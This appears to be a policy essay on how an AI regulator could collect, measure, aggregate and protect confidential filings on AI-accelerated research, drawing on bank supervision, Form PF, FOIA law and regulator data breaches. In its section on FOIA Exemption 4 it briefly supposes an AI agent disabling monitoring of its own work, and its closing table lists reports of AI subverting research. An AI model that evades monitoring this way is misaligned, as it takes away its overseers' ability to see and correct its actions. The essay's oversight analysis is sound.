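Under the Federal Reserve's policy, Silicon Valley Bank's poor governance rating in August 2022 should normally have led to an informal enforcement action, but staff still hadn't finished preparing one after more than seven months. If an AI regulator were expected to respond to a jump in automated research within weeks, the law would have to set the deadline and specify who could act without waiting for everyone else to agree.

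#### What the released documents revealed

On April 28, 2023, the Federal Reserve took the unusual step of publishing confidential supervisory information about Silicon Valley Bank, judging that substantial public interest outweighed the need for confidentiality. *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* contains 25 documents, including examination letters, ratings going back to the 2016 examination, the December memo and the draft enforcement agreement.

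The bank's public accounts already showed outsiders that its bonds had lost a lot of value. The new documents showed how much the examiners had known, when they had known it, and how favorably they had still rated the bank. The accompanying review also disclosed that the Board's staff had rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022, so they had missed the problem too.

The release was valuable, but the Federal Reserve chose which documents to publish, and did so only after a failure too big to keep quiet about. Outsiders still can't read the files on similar banks that survived, so they can't tell whether examiners made the same mistakes there and were lucky. A law on AI filings could require the regulator to publish its files after any serious incident, with trade secrets removed, instead of leaving the decision to officials the files might embarrass.

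### FSOC's unused power

FSOC can place a risky non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision, a step called designation. It hasn't designated any company since 2014 and has never designated a hedge fund, though Form PF could in theory help it find a dangerous one and designate it before it failed.

The last company FSOC designated was MetLife, a large insurer. MetLife sued and won in 2016, and FSOC gave up trying to restore the designation in 2018, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. Later that year, FSOC released Prudential, another insurer and the only company still designated.

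In 2026 FSOC voted unanimously to propose making designation harder. It would first try to deal with risky activities across a whole market, and consider a single company only if that didn't work. Before designating a company, FSOC would have to show that the benefits justified the costs, and consider how likely the company was to get into serious trouble. The company and its regulators would normally get a chance to fix the problem first. The proposal would also allow designation only if the threat was capable of "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy". Under the Biden administration, FSOC needed to find only that the threat could substantially impair the financial system.

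Supporters have reasonable arguments. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chair, thinks it is extremely difficult to predict how one company's troubles would affect the whole system, and doubts that rules designed for banks would suit many other businesses. The basis trade also supports starting with activities, because the danger came from many funds doing the same thing. SEC chair Paul Atkins would go further and have Congress remove the power.

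The proposal would still slow the response to a single firm in trouble. Archegos grew to a dangerous size in about a year, and FSOC could easily have spent that long studying swaps in general. Officials can also use Form PF to warn other regulators or to question lenders, so FSOC's lack of designations doesn't prove that the form is useless. But that lack does suggest that more data is unlikely to prompt action by a body that needs broad agreement, fears losing in court, and has doubts about its own strongest power.

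AI officials might have an easier job because they would be watching a handful of companies and wouldn't need to search thousands of filings for the dangerous one. But they would face the same arguments over how to prove a risk before it had caused harm, and a company that disagreed could sue, as MetLife did.

### Telling prevention from hindsight

Form PF has clearly improved research. Without it, economists would know much less about who sold Treasuries in 2020, or how much hedge funds owe to large banks today. Research can help prevent the next crisis if officials turn it into rules, which can take years.

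It is much harder to show that confidential data directly prevented a failure. Suppose SEC staff notice that three hedge funds have made the same risky bet with money from the same bank. They call the bank, which quietly asks the funds for more collateral, and the funds reduce their bets and survive. If the staff had missed the problem and the funds had collapsed, the public would hear about it, but it doesn't hear about the call because the filings are confidential. Even the staff can't be sure that the funds would have failed without it.

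The official reviews have the same bias. An inspector general is required to investigate when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, but not when examiners save a bank. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings to Silicon Valley Bank since 2019, and the bank had resolved more than 20 of them by the time it failed. It is unclear whether any of those fixes prevented an earlier disaster.

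Counting crises doesn't help much either, because they are rare. Suppose a serious hedge fund crisis would occur in 4 percent of years without Form PF, and the form cuts that to 2 percent. The chance of getting through 14 years without a crisis would be about 56 percent without the form and 75 percent with it. The years since 2012 haven't all been quiet, but even after 14 quiet years, someone who initially thought the form was equally likely to work or do nothing would raise their estimate that it worked to only about 57 percent.

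Comparing similar firms would give better evidence. Researchers with access to the filings could check whether advisers just large enough to file detailed quarterly reports take fewer risks than those just below the threshold. Raising that threshold, as proposed, would allow another comparison, since many advisers would stop filing quarterly at the same time. But officials would also lose much of the data they needed to see how those advisers behaved afterwards.

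An AI regulator would cover only a handful of developers, so it couldn't make comparisons like these. It could instead record each warning when it issues it, including what it expects to happen, how confident it is, and what it has asked the company to do. An inspector general could then check a random sample of the warnings every year, including those that came to nothing, and look for signs of danger in the filings that nobody had recorded.

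## Whether AI research speedups can be measured, compared and totalled

Officials can identify a dangerous firm from its filings only if its answers differ from a safe firm's. Economists at the Office of Financial Research (OFR) tested whether Form PF met this condition a few years after advisers began filing it. They found that two hedge funds could give almost the same answers even though one was several times riskier than the other. A filing on AI research would have the same weakness, as well as others that arise because there are so few companies to report on.

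### Identical filings, different risks

Flood, Monin and Bandyopadhyay (2015) invented funds for *Gauging Form PF*. They didn't need confidential filings because the blank form is public. Each fund had $500 million from investors, bought $450 million of shares and bet against another $450 million. They ranked 784 large companies by a standard formula, then picked each fund's shares at random, buying from the top fifth and betting against the bottom fifth. They balanced the holdings so that every fund would report the same size, borrowing, strategy and sensitivity to the stock market. They built 100,000 funds for each of two strategies, then used share prices from 2009 to 2013 to work out how much each fund could really lose.

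One measure was expected shortfall, a fund's average loss over its worst days or weeks. For one strategy, the riskiest fund's expected shortfall was 85 to 278 percent higher than the median fund's, depending on the definition of the worst periods. If the median fund lost $10 million in a bad period, the riskiest fund with an identical filing might lose from $18.5 million to almost $38 million.

Form PF also had a question about value at risk, the loss a fund expects to exceed on only a small share of days. Flood and colleagues generated five million more funds for each strategy and kept 100,000 that would have given the same answer to this question too. The gap between the riskiest fund and the median shrank to between 15 and 85 percent.

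Flood and Monin (2016), in *Form PF and Hedge Funds*, repeated the exercise with options. Their funds put $400 million into the same kind of share trading and used $100 million to sell options that lose money if a share price moves sharply in either direction. Among funds that reported the same value at risk, the maximum risk was on average 1.42 times the median. Among funds that left the question blank, it was 6.35 times the median, and without the options it would have been 2.39 times.

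These are extremes among simulated funds, and most of the funds with identical filings were fairly similar. Even when the funds left value at risk blank, the middle half of those with options differed by only about 27 percent of the median. But regulators care most about the extremes, and real funds can hold much more unusual positions than the simulated ones did. Some options that would pay out only in a crash count for very little on the form, because it measures an option by how much its price currently moves with the share price.

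Advisers had to report value at risk only if they "regularly" calculated it, and the form's instructions didn't define "regularly". Flood and Monin suggest making the question mandatory and specifying the method in detail, or going much further and collecting each fund's individual holdings. OFR (2016), summarizing the study, points out that asking for one specific risk figure also narrows the uncertainty about other risks. One well-chosen question can be more informative than many pages of poorly chosen ones, though the dispute over Form PF has mostly been about its length.

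Form PF has advisers calculate their own risks and report the results instead of the underlying data. The agencies therefore don't need software that can value every position, but they also can't redo the calculations in a different way when they become worried about something new. An AI regulator would have the same choice between asking a developer for an estimate of its research speedup and asking for the records behind it.

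The date of a measurement matters too. Flood and colleagues cite research showing that borrowers in one part of the repo market hid billions of dollars of borrowing at the end of each quarter. Other research they cite found that hedge funds reported far more small monthly gains than small losses, and that this pattern tended to vanish just before an audit. An AI developer could pause some of its research agents for the last few days of a quarter, so regulators should ask for an average over the whole quarter.

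### The same answer, different speedups

Suppose a form asked AI developers how much faster AI had made their coding, and two developers both reported a fivefold speedup. Amdahl's law gives the overall research speedup as 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s), where f is the share of research time that coding took before AI and s is the speedup on coding. If the first developer's researchers used to spend 40 percent of their time on coding, its overall speedup is 1 / (0.6 + 0.08), or 1.47. If the second's spent 20 percent, its overall speedup is 1 / (0.8 + 0.04), or 1.19. Over a year, AI would give the first developer more than five months of extra progress and the second a little over two.

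A regulator could apply OFR's method to a draft AI form before anyone had to file it. It would invent companies that gave identical answers on the form and check how much their overall speedups could differ. If the regulator knew only that coding was five times faster and had previously taken between 10 and 60 percent of research time, the overall speedup could be anywhere from 1.09 to 1.92. Asking for coding's exact share of research time, f, would remove most of that uncertainty, much as the question about value at risk did for hedge funds.

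The question would have to specify when to measure f, because two honest companies could easily read a vague question in different ways. At the developer where coding used to take 40 percent of research time, it takes about 12 percent now that it is five times faster. If the developer put today's 12 percent into the formula, it would get a speedup of only 1.1 instead of 1.47.

#### What the formula leaves out

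Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI doesn't create more chips. Suppose that out of every 100 hours of research, coding took 40, waiting for experiments took 30 and everything else took 30. If AI cuts coding to 8 hours and nothing else changes, the total falls to 68 hours, a speedup of 1.47. But researchers who write code faster will want to run more experiments on the same chips. If the longer queue raises the waiting time from 30 hours to 40, the total is 78 hours and the speedup is 1.28. AI could also raise the speedup, for example by helping researchers choose better experiments so that they need fewer.

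People also change what they do when part of their work takes less time. They may write tools or test ideas that they would once have rejected as not worth the effort. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which AI agents significantly increased the amount of code developers produced, but not the amount of software the firms released. AI research differs from ordinary software development, but a filing that counted lines of code could still lead officials to overestimate how much AI had sped up the research.

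Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has used figures that Anthropic published for the second quarter of 2026 to try to estimate how much faster its researchers had become. Work other than coding limits how far code output can rise. If each project needs a fixed mix of work and coding originally took half the time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. A larger increase would mean that AI had sped up the other work too, or that people were writing code they wouldn't have written before. Those explanations imply very different speedups. Kwa says others at METR disagree with both his assumptions and his conclusion, so even specialists looking at the same figures may not agree on a number.

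### How a speedup of 12 can also be a speedup of 2

Anthropic's staff informally report that its internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. METR estimates that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before. Both could be right, because they measure different things.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall rate of AI progress requires more than doubling the speed of research on model designs. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment of Anthropic or see the confidential version. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently its design turns that power into ability. If each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. To double the total to four while computing power still contributes one, better designs have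 to contribute three, so research on designs must go three times as fast. If designs had been responsible for two-thirds of progress instead of half, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Better designs require computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace of research depends on the square root of each. Making research two to three times faster without more computing power then requires the equivalent of four to nine times as much work from each researcher. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the increase needed today is tenfold.

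That is close to what Anthropic's staff report, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the result depends heavily on the assumption that researchers' work and computing power matter equally. If work counted for two-thirds instead of half, tripling the pace of research would take only about five times as much work. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

In the same month, one company could truthfully report a speedup of about 12 for its researchers, 3 for its research on better designs, and 2 for its models. A form would have to specify which one to report. The speedup of the models is the most important for judging how soon dangerous abilities might arrive, but that of the researchers might give earlier warning.

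### What was known in late 2026

#### Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), detailed in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the real figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

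The main measurement uses an index that combines models' scores on many tests. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower either because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

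*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of this, and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old pace. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a research speedup of about 1.7. The true figure would be higher if AI was already helping in 2024 and 2025, because the old pace would then include some of that help.

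Anthropic had to decide for itself whether it had reached a speedup of 2, because its safety policy uses that number as a threshold. The version in force since July 2026 compares overall progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and requires AI to be a plausible cause of the increase. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

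METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had written in its filing for an initial public offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

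Confidential access helped here, since METR could see doubts that the public version left out. But no one can measure a speedup precisely enough to apply a threshold of exactly 2. A law that imposed new duties at 2 would encourage companies to choose the analysis that gave 1.97. It would be safer to start the duties when a speedup of 2 becomes reasonably likely, or to attach them to figures that officials can check.

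#### Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

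The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His remark is hard to reconcile with the October report, but both could be true. AI's contribution may have grown in between, or Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking of different gains. AI can also speed up research while overall progress stays steady. If better designs get harder to find each year, a lab's progress might have slowed without AI, and AI may be keeping the index on its earlier trend.

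The two reports can't show whether Anthropic's research is accelerating while Google's isn't, because the companies used different indexes, periods and definitions. A regulator that received both reports as confidential filings could not tell any better than the public can. It would need to make both companies run the same tests on their old and new models and calculate growth the same way.

#### Forecasts that depend on a single company

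Forecasts of AI progress now depend partly on these uncertain estimates. On November 10, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Everyone who wrote the update now thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research.

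METR also tracks the length of tasks AI can handle, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. It reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. This is strong evidence that AI can do more of the work of research, but it doesn't show how much faster research is going, because faster coding doesn't shorten the wait for chips.

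### What an auditor could check

The cleanest way to find out what would have happened without AI is an experiment that randomly decides, for each task, whether someone may use AI. METR did this with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and found that AI slowed them down by about 20 percent. It began a larger study that August with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts the results. More and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the study would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

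AI developers would have the same trouble with their own staff, and few would want to take AI away from their best researchers for a regulator's benefit. Asking staff how much AI helps isn't reliable either. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the number of people surveyed and the framing of the questions, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

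ARI wants its filings to rely on measures that an examiner can verify, but an auditor could confirm much more of some measures than of others.

| Measure | What an auditor could examine | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents' share of research computing | Data center logs and cloud bills | Which jobs count as research |
| Human review rate | Records of who approved each change and when | Whether reviewers understood what they approved |
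| Growth in models' test scores | The results of running the same tests again | Whether the tests resemble real research |
| Staff estimates of their own speedup | The survey questions and every answer | Whether people can judge their own speed |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | The company's data and reasoning | What would have happened without AI |

The measures at the top of the table would be the most useful to an auditor, but they show how much research is automated, not how much faster it has become. A developer whose agents use 60 percent of its research computing might be working twice as fast as before, or might be wasting much of that computing. Estimating a speedup from the records requires assumptions, which the filing should state.

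Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals instead of relying on one, and want companies to start recording them now in standard formats that they could share later. They also suggest that planners rethink their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. An auditor would first have to ask what "half" refers to, which could be tasks, the hours people used to spend, or computing power.

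Judging by METR's work at Anthropic, a regulator would need about 12 or 13 full-time people to cover five developers every quarter at the same intensity, slightly fewer than the 15 on the San Francisco Fed's team for Silicon Valley Bank at the end of 2022. That is a modest staff, but getting precise estimates would be harder. METR's people had far more access than the public has, and their speedup estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Officials should expect a range from each company and pay most attention to how that range changes over time.

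### Adding up a handful of companies

Supporters of confidential filing usually promise to publish totals or averages, and Chan and colleagues suggest this too. Publishing totals works for hedge funds because there are so many of them. OFR's data for the end of 2013 included more than 6,000 hedge fund filings, so a fund that subtracted its own figures from a total would learn almost nothing about any other fund. ARI's rule would cover only a handful of developers, and even the broader rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have covered at most 15 companies.

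Speedups can't be totalled in any case, since a speedup of 2 at one company and 3 at another doesn't make a speedup of 5. Averages can also mislead. If one developer has a speedup of 5 and four others have none (a figure of 1 each), the average is 1.8, which looks like moderate progress everywhere even though only one developer has sped up.

If five developers report how much computing power their research agents use, a regulator can add up the figures, but the total could reveal how much one company uses.

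| Developer | Units of computing power |
|---|---|
| A | 70 |
| B | 24 |
| C | 3 |
| D | 2 |
| E | 1 |
| Published total | 100 |

Developer B subtracts its own 24 from the total and knows that the other four use 76 between them. A therefore uses at most 76, a limit within 9 percent of its actual use. If B guesses that the three small developers use about 5 units together, its estimate for A falls to 71. A member of the public can infer from the same total only that nobody uses more than 100. B, A's closest competitor, therefore learns the most from the total, although confidentiality was mainly meant to keep A's figure from B.

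#### The p-percent rule

Statistical agencies have the same problem when they publish figures for an industry with one or two dominant firms. The US Census Bureau and others use a test called the p-percent rule. The agency subtracts the two largest contributions from the total and withholds the total if what remains is too small compared with the largest:

withhold if T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

where T is the total, x₁ is the largest contribution, x₂ is the second largest, and p is a percentage that the agency chooses. The left side is exactly how far off B would be if it assumed that A was responsible for everything else. Here it is 100 − 70 − 24, or 6, which is 8.6 percent of A's 70. An agency that set p at 10 would withhold the total, while one that set it at 5 would publish it.

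The rule doesn't always block a total for five companies. If each of them used 20 units, the remainder would be 60, or 300 percent of the largest, and the agency could safely publish the total. The agency would always have to withhold a total for two companies, because the remainder would be zero.

Under this rule, an AI regulator could have to withhold the total just when the public most needed it. Suppose the five developers started out fairly even, at 30, 28, 20, 12 and 10. The remainder after the two largest would be 42, well above 10 percent of 30, so the regulator would publish the total. If one developer then pulled far ahead and the figures became 70, 24, 3, 2 and 1, the remainder would be 6, below 10 percent of 70, and the regulator would withhold the total. Readers who knew the rule might guess why, so withholding the total wouldn't completely hide the change.

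The regulator would also have to check whether anything else it published revealed the figures it withheld. If it withheld the computing power that agents used for research but published the total and the figures for every other purpose, anyone could work out the missing number by subtraction. Similarly, when a new company crossed the reporting threshold, much of the increase in the next total could be that company's own figure. Averages can also reveal too much when they are very high or very low. If five developers have an average human review rate of 2 percent, none of them can have a rate above 10 percent.

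#### Ranges, delays and indexes

The regulator could publish a range instead of a total. If it reported that the five developers used between 50 and 150 units, B could conclude only that A used no more than 126, which is 80 percent above A's actual use. The public would also learn much less, since the total could almost triple without leaving the range. Narrower ranges would show growth sooner but protect A less.

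Delaying publication makes the figures less valuable to competitors but no harder to work out. If A doubles its computing power every year, a figure from two years ago is a quarter of what it uses today. B could still learn how fast A's computing power had been growing and project the trend forward. Old totals would help check how well officials had read the evidence, but they wouldn't show that research was accelerating now.

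An index would probably suit AI best. The regulator would set the first quarter at 100, whatever the real total was, and publish only changes from that level. If total computing use rose by 30 percent, the index would rise to 130. If B's own use rose by only 5 percent, B would learn that its rivals' combined use had grown by more than 30 percent, but not how much computing power A had, unless B already knew its own share of the total. Outside estimates of companies' computing use could help B guess that share. Chan and colleagues encourage independent researchers to make such estimates from public sources, which would improve public understanding but also make it easier to infer rivals' computing use from the index.

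An index also can't hide the growth of a company that dominates it. If A grew by 40 percent while the other companies didn't grow at all, the index would rise by 28 percent, and most people in the industry would guess that A was responsible. The regulator could make A's growth less obvious by giving each company's growth equal weight, but A's 40 percent would then raise the index by only 8 percent, and the public might miss the acceleration.

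The regulator could also publish a judgment without the figures behind it, as METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An AI regulator could do the same every quarter, stating whether it thinks research is accelerating, how confident it is, and what kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

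## Whether the data can be protected once the government holds it

Anthropic let METR see confidential data on the condition that Anthropic could redact parts of what METR published. A company filing with the government would have no such power. It would have to rely on disclosure law, the regulator's computer security, and the discretion of every official who received a copy.

### What current law would protect

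ARI relies on FOIA's existing exemptions to protect its proposed filings and doesn't propose a new secrecy law. Suppose Congress adopts that plan, and a journalist asks the regulator for a developer's latest filing, which shows that AI agents use 45 percent of the developer's research computing. A competitor could make the same request. Nazareth and Tahyar cite a 2011 study finding that over 70 percent of FOIA requests to the SEC came from commercial organizations that used the data in their business.

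The regulator would probably refuse under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person or company. Courts read "trade secret" narrowly. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC limits the term to a secret plan, formula, process or device used to make something for sale. A developer's training methods would probably qualify. The 45 percent figure probably wouldn't, so the regulator would have to show that the figure is confidential commercial information.

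#### The Argus Leader ruling

The leading case on what counts as confidential is the Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps, and the department refused to say. Under the test that many courts then used, the department had to show that releasing the figures would probably cause the stores substantial competitive harm. The trial judge accepted that the grocery business was highly competitive and that release could do some harm, but didn't find that the harm would be substantial, and ordered the department to release the figures. The department didn't appeal, but a grocery trade association took over the case and won in the Supreme Court.

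The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test and gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. The stores' figures qualified because the stores kept them private and the government had promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether information can be confidential without such a promise.

The ruling especially helps mandatory filings. Before it, the appeals court in Washington protected information that companies volunteered if they normally kept it private, but applied the harder test to information that the government required. The same definition now covers both kinds.

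The developer would still have to show that it kept the 45 percent figure private. Courts look at how many employees can see the information, whether the company marks it as confidential, and whether it is already public. An executive who said in an interview that agents were using nearly half of the company's research computing could undermine the claim. The regulator could also undermine it by warning companies that it might release the information, since several courts have refused protection after such a warning. Courts also require agencies to explain what harm they expect from disclosure, but they disagree about what kind of harm counts, which has revived some of the old argument about competition.

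#### What Exemption 4 might miss

The 45 percent figure would probably stay secret, but other records about the same developer might not.

Suppose the developer reports that an agent disabled the monitoring of its own work. To keep the report confidential, the regulator would have to show that it was commercial, and it's unclear whether a court would agree. Embarrassment alone isn't enough. One court held that records of medical emergencies on flights weren't commercial because the emergencies were chance events. Another wasn't persuaded that information about Volkswagen's compliance program was commercial. Nuclear plants' safety reports did qualify, partly because their release could affect the fortunes of the companies that ran the plants, but in 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that such consequences aren't sufficient by themselves.

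It is also uncertain whether Exemption 4 would protect the results of the regulator's own tests of the developer's models. In 1969 a court held that the government's test results on hearing aids fell outside the exemption, because the manufacturers had supplied only the hearing aids and the government had produced the data. But another court protected inspectors' notes on the weight, color and sugar content of a company's raisins. Exemption 4 would protect the parts of an examiner's memo that summarize the company's figures, but probably not the parts that give the examiner's own analysis. Exemption 5 might cover some of that analysis if the examiner wrote it as advice before the regulator made a decision.

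#### The Trade Secrets Act

Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. The requirement comes from the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and much other confidential business information unless a law authorizes them to. Penalties include up to a year in prison and dismissal. A company can't sue under the Act itself, but it can ask a court to block an agency release that would violate it. The Act mainly covers government staff, but ARI's plan would also let accredited private firms inspect developers' internal records.

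#### What a new statute would have to add

The stronger financial protections wouldn't fill these gaps. Exemption 8 covers financial institutions, the Form PF provisions cover investment advisers' records, and the bank examination privilege belongs to bank supervisors. Congress would have to write equivalents for AI. A good statute would:

- exempt from FOIA both the filings and what officials produce from them, including examiners' findings and test results
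- stop private litigants from demanding the regulator's copy, while letting them seek the original records from the company
- let a company show the regulator its lawyers' advice without giving up the right to withhold it from others
- bind every agency, contractor and private examiner that receives the data, and limit what they may use it for
- create a specific offense for leaking the data
- set security standards and a deadline for telling companies about a breach
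- specify what the regulator must publish, and when the secrecy ends.

The wording of a confidentiality provision would matter. Nazareth and Tahyar point out that the Dodd-Frank Act requires FSOC and the Office of Financial Research to keep the data they collect confidential, but the same section makes that data subject to FOIA. Nazareth and Tahyar couldn't predict how a court would reconcile the two requirements.

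### Two breaches at financial regulators

#### The OCC's email

On February 11, 2025, Microsoft warned the OCC that an administrator account was behaving strangely in the agency's email system. The OCC confirmed the intrusion and shut the account down the next day. The intruder had been reading staff email since May 2023, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Tech Monitor, citing Bloomberg, dates the start to June 2023 and puts the number of emails at more than 150,000. The victims included some of the agency's most senior supervisors.

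In its notice to Congress that April, the OCC (2025) said the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" at the agency.

*Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that banks were worried about more than their finances, because they regularly gave the OCC assessments of weaknesses in their computer systems. Some also feared that the emails contained details from national security letters, which are secret government demands for records that can name the targets of terrorism and espionage investigations. In mid-April, the OCC did not yet know exactly what the intruder had taken, and nobody had publicly identified the intruder. Some banks had learned how serious the breach was only from news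 reports that month. A bank that suffers a serious computer incident itself must tell its regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has happened.

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, and Banking Dive reports that Bank of America did too. Citigroup continued because it hadn't been sending its most sensitive information by email. Examiners could still see records on site, so supervision didn't stop. But David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, called the banks' response "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". An AI regulator overseeing five companies could lose much of its information if two of them reacted the same way.

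#### The SEC's filing system

Public companies file their reports with the SEC through a system called EDGAR. They can send a test filing first to check that the system will accept the real one, and some include their unpublished earnings in the test. According to the SEC (2019), a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got into EDGAR in 2016 and took these files. Traders used them to buy and sell shares ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October, and made at least $4.1 million.

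SEC technical staff found and fixed the software flaw in 2016 and reported the incident to the Department of Homeland Security. Jay Clayton, who became SEC chairman in May 2017, didn't learn of it until that August, through an enforcement investigation, according to his *Testimony on "Oversight of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission"* (2017). He told the public in September.

The SEC had no need for real earnings in test filings, and the hacker would have had much less to steal if the system had rejected them. An AI regulator should be careful about attachments for the same reason. A developer that has to report one percentage might send the whole internal presentation it came from, including research plans the regulator didn't request.

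### The bank agencies' 2026 commitments

In July 2026 the three federal bank agencies (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) agreed on a common way to handle the most sensitive examination material. Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) gives examples such as diagrams of a bank's computer network, detailed results of tests in which hired hackers try to break in, and plans for replacing senior executives. The bank tells examiners which documents it considers highly sensitive and discusses with them how to review those documents. Examiners may read a document at the bank, view it on the bank's own systems, or accept a summary or a redacted version. They can still take a copy if they need one for the record and their superiors approve.

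*Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators*, a framework from the financial industry trade group SIFMA, discourages sending sensitive material even by encrypted email or through regulators' own file portals. It favors letting examiners view the files on systems the bank controls.

The agencies also promise to tell affected banks about a serious breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours. The FDIC (2026) says in its press release that the 72 hours start at discovery, but under the statement itself they start only once the agency has good reason to believe a breach has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. In 2025 the OCC confirmed the intrusion on February 12 and in mid-April still hadn't determined whether it needed to alert particular banks, so under the statement's wording the 72 hours might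 not have started after two months.

The promise is also subject to "applicable legal considerations". Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal Banking Agencies Adopt Coordinated Approach to Protect Highly Sensitive Information* (2026) notes that the agencies don't define this phrase. Banks can't enforce the promise in court. A law on AI filings could do better by requiring an early warning to every company whose data might be involved, followed by details as investigators found them.

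Leaving records with the company would work well for AI oversight. Examiners could check computing logs at the company's offices and take away only the totals. The regulator would then hold less that a hacker could steal, and usually less that it could have to release under FOIA, which generally covers only records that an agency has obtained and controls. But an inspector general couldn't easily check the examiners' work later, and the company might alter or delete the logs they had seen. The regulator could require the company to preserve the files and could keep a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

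### What a thief would gain

Stolen financial data often loses its value quickly. The EDGAR traders had to act before each company announced its earnings. A thief who broke into the Form PF database in early March would find many hedge funds' positions from the end of December, which the funds might have sold by then. Some of the information in AI filings would stay valuable for much longer.

| Stolen record | What a thief could do with it | How long it would probably stay useful |
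|---|---|---|
| Unpublished earnings | Trade before the announcement | Hours to weeks |
| Hedge fund's quarterly positions | Copy the fund or bet against it | Days to months |
| Current report on a fund in trouble | Bet that the fund will have to sell | Hours to days |
| Diagram of a bank's network | Plan a break-in | Until the bank rebuilds the network |
| AI developer's automation figures | Judge how fast the developer is moving | Months, or longer as part of a series |
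| Reports of AI subverting research | Look for weak points in the developer's controls | Until the developer fixes them |
| Research methods in supporting records | Skip the experiments that led to them | Until the thief would have discovered them anyway |

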